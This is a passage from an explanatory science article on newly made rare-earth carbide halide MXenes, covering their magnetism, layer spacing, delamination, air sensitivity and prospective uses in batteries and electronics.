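| Erbium | ferromagnetic | ferromagnetic | 2.55 | 2.1 K |
| Lutetium | no magnetic order | paramagnetic | 0 | – |

The prediction and the measurement disagree for four of the five magnetic metals. For holmium, the measurements also conflict with each other. The Ningbo compounds are ferromagnetic and order at a temperature at least nine times as high as that of Ho2CF2, which is antiferromagnetic.

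The de Gennes factor in the table gives a rough check on such temperatures. It equals (g − 1)² J(J + 1), where J is the total angular momentum of the ion and g relates J to the ion's magnetic moment. Among rare-earth compounds with the same structure, the spins of neighbouring ions interact more strongly when this factor is larger, and the ordering temperature is usually higher. The factor is 15.75 for gadolinium (J = 7/2, g = 2) and 2.55 for erbium (J = 15/2, g = 1.2).

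A gadolinium compound should therefore order magnetically at about six times the temperature of the matching erbium compound, but the highest Curie temperature from Ningbo is only 1.7 times the lowest. The rule has many exceptions because the surrounding atoms also affect each ion. Still, such a narrow range suggests that something other than the ordinary interaction between 4f spins determined the temperatures.

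Missing carbon is a plausible cause. The title of a 1995 paper from Simon's group includes the formula Y2Br2C1−x, which means that this type of crystal can form with some carbon sites empty. Each empty site leaves four electrons that carbon would have taken up, and mobile electrons can align the magnetic moments of distant atoms. The Ningbo method inserts carbon into a solid full of spare electrons, so an incomplete reaction would leave some of those electrons behind. Pr2CBr, which has one spare electron per formula unit, is a ferromagnetic metal. If the Ningbo powders also kept spare electrons, they could be truly ferromagnetic even though the ideal compounds, which the Linköping team modelled, are antiferromagnets.

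Impurities could also contribute. Copper can be ruled out because it is not magnetic, but leftover monohalide cannot. Oxygen is a well-known source of error in this temperature range because it is magnetic, freezes at 54 kelvins and changes structure at 44. A little trapped air can look like a magnetic transition, though it would not produce the loop at 2 kelvins. An antiferromagnet with slightly tilted moments can also produce a small loop, so the size of the magnetisation matters.

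The 2024 temperatures may no longer be the group's best values. Nature's *インターカレーションによる磁性半導体ランタノイドMXeneの合成*, a short Japanese summary of the July 2026 paper, reports ferromagnetic behaviour and the same band gaps as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' announcement, so the higher range in that announcement was not a mistake. Neither account gives a Curie temperature. If the new band gaps came from better samples, the magnetic results may have changed too.

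## Are the new compounds two-dimensional, and can they be used?

The Linköping and Ningbo teams both made powders of stacked sheets. Fang and colleagues describe accordion-like grains of Er2CCl2, and the Linköping team calls its own products multilayer MXenes. The preprint's main text reports no separation into single sheets. The eleven compounds are therefore layered solids that might yield two-dimensional sheets but are not yet strictly two-dimensional.

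Whether the sheets are separated matters most for surface area. Linköping University says the main attraction of MXenes is their extremely large surface area relative to weight. A gram of fully separated Tm2CF2 sheets would have a surface of about 350 square metres, compared with about 0.2 square metres for a gram of plates one micrometre thick, each containing 1,600 sheets.

Separating the sheets should also change the electronic properties somewhat. Fang and colleagues calculated that a single sheet of Gd2CCl2 has a direct band gap of 0.54 eV, while the stack has an indirect gap of 0.38 eV.

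### The gap between sheets

| Compound | One sheet plus one gap | Sheet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tm2CF2 | 0.625 nm | 0.482 nm | 0.143 nm |
| Ho2CF2 | 0.632 nm | 0.488 nm | 0.144 nm |
| Ho2CBr2 | 0.976 nm | 0.654 nm | 0.322 nm |
| Ti3C2Cl2, for comparison | 1.108 nm | 0.84 nm | about 0.27 nm |

The gap in the table is the distance between the centres of the atoms on two facing surfaces, so it is not empty space. A fluoride ion is about 0.27 nanometres wide, nearly twice the gap in the fluorides. The layers fit together because the atoms of one sit in the hollows of the other. The bromine atoms in Ho2CBr2 also touch across the gap. Only about half of the bromide's extra height comes from the wider gap, and the rest from the thicker sheet.

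The bromides' sheets should be easier to separate than the fluorides'. In Ho2CF2, each fluorine atom also bonds to a metal atom in the next sheet. In Ho2CBr2, the distance between the bromine atom and the metal atom in the next sheet is roughly 0.5 nanometres, nearly twice as long, so only van der Waals attraction holds the sheets together. Druffel and colleagues calculated that the sheets of Y2CCl2 are far easier to separate than those of Y2CF2 for the same reason.

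Sheets with a wide gap between them can still be hard to separate. The gap in Ti3C2Cl2 is almost twice as wide as those in the fluorides, yet *Delamination of Chlorine-Terminated MXene Produced Using Molten Salt Etching* (Zhang, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes it as hard to delaminate because its sheets attract one another strongly and repel water. *Tunable Surface Chemistry of Molten Salt Derived MXenes for Data‐Driven Electrochemical Materials* notes that larger halogens widen the spacing in titanium MXenes, but also that the halogen-covered sheets attract one another more strongly. The new bromides should therefore separate more easily than the new fluorides, though perhaps not as easily as their wide gap suggests.

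### Inserting lithium

In *Operando imaging of intercalation memory in MXenes* (2026), researchers shook multilayer Ti3C2Tx, the standard MXene, with a lithium chloride solution for just 16 minutes and obtained mostly single sheets. The usual method is poorly suited to the new compounds because it relies on water, which halogen-covered surfaces repel and which would probably attack rare-earth carbides. *Chloride Ions* (2026) describes a mixture that makes Ti3C2Tx separate spontaneously, but the mixture contains hydrofluoric and hydrochloric acid.

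Zhang, Shevchuk and colleagues separated Ti3C2Cl2 into single sheets without water. Working under argon, they stirred the powder for 24 hours with lithium chloride in dry dimethyl sulfoxide, so that lithium ions entered the gaps between its layers. They then washed it with another solvent, N-methylformamide, until it swelled to about five times its original volume. Further washing and shaking released the sheets. Films made from them had a conductivity of about 8,000 siemens per centimetre, compared with 2,100 for films made with the older reagent, n-butyllithium.

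For the new compounds, n-butyllithium might nevertheless be the better choice. Lithium ions are positive, so a sheet can take them in only if it also has negative charge to balance them. The sheets of Ti3C2Cl2 are metallic and hold extra electrons easily. In the rare-earth compounds, the halogen and carbon atoms have already taken up all the available electrons, and any extra ones must occupy levels above the band gap. Lithium chloride supplies no electrons, but n-butyllithium does:

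M2CBr2 + x C4H9Li → LixM2CBr2 + (x/2) C8H18

Closely related compounds can hold alkali metal ions between their sheets, as the Iowa chemists' yttrium chloride carbides do. But lithium might pull bromine off the surface to form lithium bromide. This could turn Pr2CBr2 into the metallic Pr2CBr.

### Swapping the surface atoms

The Linköping team suggests that replacing fluorine with bromine could help to separate MXene sheets, citing *Simultaneously tuning interlayer spacing and termination of MXenes by Lewis-basic halides* (2022). In that study, Zhang, Chang and colleagues treated acid-etched Ti3C2Tx with a molten mixture of aluminium, sodium and potassium bromides. The combined thickness of one sheet and one gap grew from 1.12 to 1.47 nanometres, and the researchers could then separate single sheets.

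Zhang, Chang and colleagues attribute that expansion mainly to sodium and potassium ions that entered the gaps, rather than to bromine. When they varied the mixture, the spacing grew steadily with the amount of sodium and potassium. The MXene's bromine content stayed near 1% of the atoms until aluminium bromide made up less than half of the melt, when it rose to about 4%. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for inserting ions than for changing the surface atoms.

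The treatment might not work on the rare-earth fluorides, because rare-earth metals bind fluorine very strongly. It is also unnecessary when the team can make the bromides directly.

Other exchanges would upset the charge balance. *Recent Advances in Non‐Ti MXenes* describes replacing chlorine or bromine with sulfur, selenium, tellurium or NH groups in molten salts at 300 °C. These groups usually have a charge of 2−, so two of them would need two more electrons than a rare-earth carbide sheet can supply. Iodine has the same charge as bromine, so it would be a more promising replacement.

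Crystal size also matters because a flake can't be wider than the crystal it comes from. Crystals grow for only minutes in the Linköping reaction, so slow furnace growth may be a better source of large flakes. But even after keeping Y2CF2 at 1240 °C for three days, Druffel and colleagues got crystals too small and intergrown for single-crystal diffraction.

### What happens in air

Fresh Tm2CF2 is green, but in air it gradually turns light red and seems to expand. The Linköping team attributes these changes to a reaction with oxygen or water. After a month, X-ray diffraction still shows some of the MXene. The team also photographed the other powders as they sat in air for up to a month.

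The colour change alone is weak evidence of a reaction. Green Y2CF2 crystals also turned red when Druffel and colleagues ground them in a glovebox without air or water. The green comes from light reflecting off flat crystal faces, and grinding destroys those faces. Reflection explains the fluorides' green colour more simply than defects that absorb red light would.

The swelling is harder to explain without a reaction. If the carbon in Tm2CF2 behaves as a 4− ion, water could convert it to methane:

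Tm2CF2 + 4 H2O → 2 Tm(OH)2F + CH4

The solid product would take up more room than the MXene, and escaping gas could push the grains apart. But the powder also contains the carbide Tm2C3, and rare-earth carbides react with water. This impurity may cause some or all of the swelling, and testing a purer sample would show how much.

The start of the reaction is clearer in Y2CF2. Druffel and colleagues found that its crystal structure survived one to four weeks in air, but its surface changed. After a week, the surface had two yttrium atoms per fluorine atom instead of one, and much of the yttrium there appeared to be carbonate. Even in a sample exposed to air only briefly during loading into the instrument, about three-quarters of the yttrium signal came from an oxidised form. The measurement reaches only a few nanometres deep, roughly ten sheets.

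A surviving diffraction pattern is therefore little evidence that single sheets would survive. The exposed yttrium crystals developed rainbow stripes, which usually indicate a film at least tens of nanometres thick. Forming such a film would consume dozens of sheets. A large grain can lose that many and still diffract well, but a thin flake would be gone.

Druffel and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of Y2CF2 to how easily it gives up electrons. They calculated that removing one takes about 3.8 eV, low enough that both oxygen and water can accept it. The new compounds have similar bonding and are probably sensitive for the same reason. The bromides may be more sensitive, because rare-earth bromides dissolve in water and would not form a protective layer.

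### Lessons from titanium

Titanium MXenes also oxidise. Jain (2026), in *Controlling Oxidation Lets Researchers Tune Charge Transport In Ti2CTx MXene Devices*, reports that single layers of Ti2CTx become insulating as they oxidise, while thicker flakes keep some conducting regions inside. Ti2CTx has two metal layers per sheet, like the new compounds.

Trapped water can reverse this pattern. In an abstract for a 2025 Materials Research Society (MRS) meeting, researchers report that single flakes of Ti3C2Tx withstand 600 °C in air, while stacks can oxidise at 300 °C because of water between the flakes. Stacks dried in a vacuum above 500 °C also withstand 600 °C. The Linköping method has an advantage because it makes the compounds without water, but they would need dry storage to stay free of it.

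A uniform halogen surface also helps titanium MXenes stay conductive in air. Research & Development World reports that Ti3C2Cl2 films lost 12.5% of their conductivity in four weeks of air exposure, compared with 86.5% for a material with both chlorine and oxygen on its surfaces. The new compounds have uniform surfaces too, but so does Y2CF2, which still oxidises, so the choice of metal appears to matter more.

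### Batteries and water

Linköping University mentions water purification, energy storage, telecommunications and biomedicine as possible uses of MXenes. These claims are about MXenes as a family and apply poorly to the new compounds.

*Machine learning assisted High-Throughput study of M4X3Tx MXenes* (2026) attributes the performance of titanium, niobium and tantalum MXenes in lithium batteries to their high conductivity and wide spacing. The new compounds are semiconductors, and the fluorides have narrow band gaps. Zhang, Chang and colleagues also note that fluorine on the surface hinders lithium movement.

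The metals' weight is an even greater problem. One lithium ion per formula unit would give Ti2CCl2 a capacity of 150 milliampere-hours per gram, but Tm2CF2 only 69 and Ho2CBr2 only 53. The bromide-treated Ti3C2Tx stored 229, which Tm2CF2 could match only by taking in more than three lithium ions per formula unit. Wang and colleagues found that their directly made MXenes store lithium very well, so direct synthesis does not in itself prevent good storage.

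Fluoride-ion batteries might suit these materials better. The Linköping preprint cites work on yttrium carbide, Y2C, as an electrode that takes up and releases fluorine. Removing both fluorine atoms from Y2CF2 would give a theoretical capacity of 235 milliampere-hours per gram, but the heavier lanthanide fluorides would again store less per gram.

A material used to purify water must stay intact in it, and these compounds probably would not. They could also release rare-earth ions into the water, and biomedical uses would face the same difficulty inside the body. In telecommunications, MXenes are usually proposed for antennas and shielding, which need metallic conduction.

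### Electronics, light and magnetism

The band gaps and the predicted magnetism suggest other uses, but the preprint's main text reports no device. China's Science and Technology Daily mentions low-power logic, high-frequency communications, magnetic sensors and quantum computing as potential uses for the related Ningbo compounds.

| Use | Form and purity needed | Protection needed | Thulium needed, if made from Tm2CF2 |
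|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium battery | powder, mostly pure, with room for ions | sealed cell | about 200 kg per electric car, at one lithium ion per formula unit |
| Solar cell | continuous film, very pure | sealed from air and moisture | about 8 g per square metre for a film 1 micrometre thick |
| Transistor | one clean flake or a very thin film | airtight coating | about 6 mg for a 10-nanometre film on a 30-centimetre wafer |
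| Magnetic memory or spin filter | thin film without magnetic impurities | airtight coating and, so far, deep cooling | about the same as for a transistor |

Rare-earth supply would therefore limit batteries far more than electronics. For a transistor, the harder requirements are purity and thickness. A researcher could pick one good flake out of an impure powder for a first test, but manufacturing would need a uniform film. Zr2CCl2 has been grown from vapour on zirconium foil, which suggests one way to make such films, but its sheets stand upright and would not suit a flat transistor.

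Even a perfect film might make slow electronics. Druffel and colleagues calculated that electrons in Y2CF2 respond to a voltage as if they had twice the mass of a free electron, and holes as if they had four times that mass. In silicon, the figures are roughly 0.3 and 0.4 times the mass of a free electron. If the new fluorides are similar to Y2CF2, they would be better suited to switches that need little current than to fast processors.

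A solar cell would not need separate sheets. A film of Y2CF2 0.9 micrometres thick would absorb about 95% of the blue and green light that enters it. But Tm2CF2, with a gap of 2.07 eV, would absorb little red light and no infrared, which together carry more than half of the sun's energy. One of the compounds with a smaller gap would be a better choice.

Druffel and colleagues also suggest using Y2CF2 as an electron emitter, a surface that releases electrons into a vacuum. The loosely held electrons that make the compound sensitive to air would be useful here, and the vacuum would protect it. This use wouldn't require single sheets. However, the compound's calculated work function of 3.8 eV is well above the roughly 2.7 eV of lanthanum hexaboride, a common emitter, so it would need some other advantage.

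Temperature is another problem for spintronic devices. Even the highest Curie temperature in the 2024 Ningbo preprint, 60 kelvins, is below the boiling point of liquid nitrogen at normal pressure, 77 kelvins. Most of the new compounds should also be antiferromagnets, which can't by themselves replace a ferromagnetic layer in a memory.
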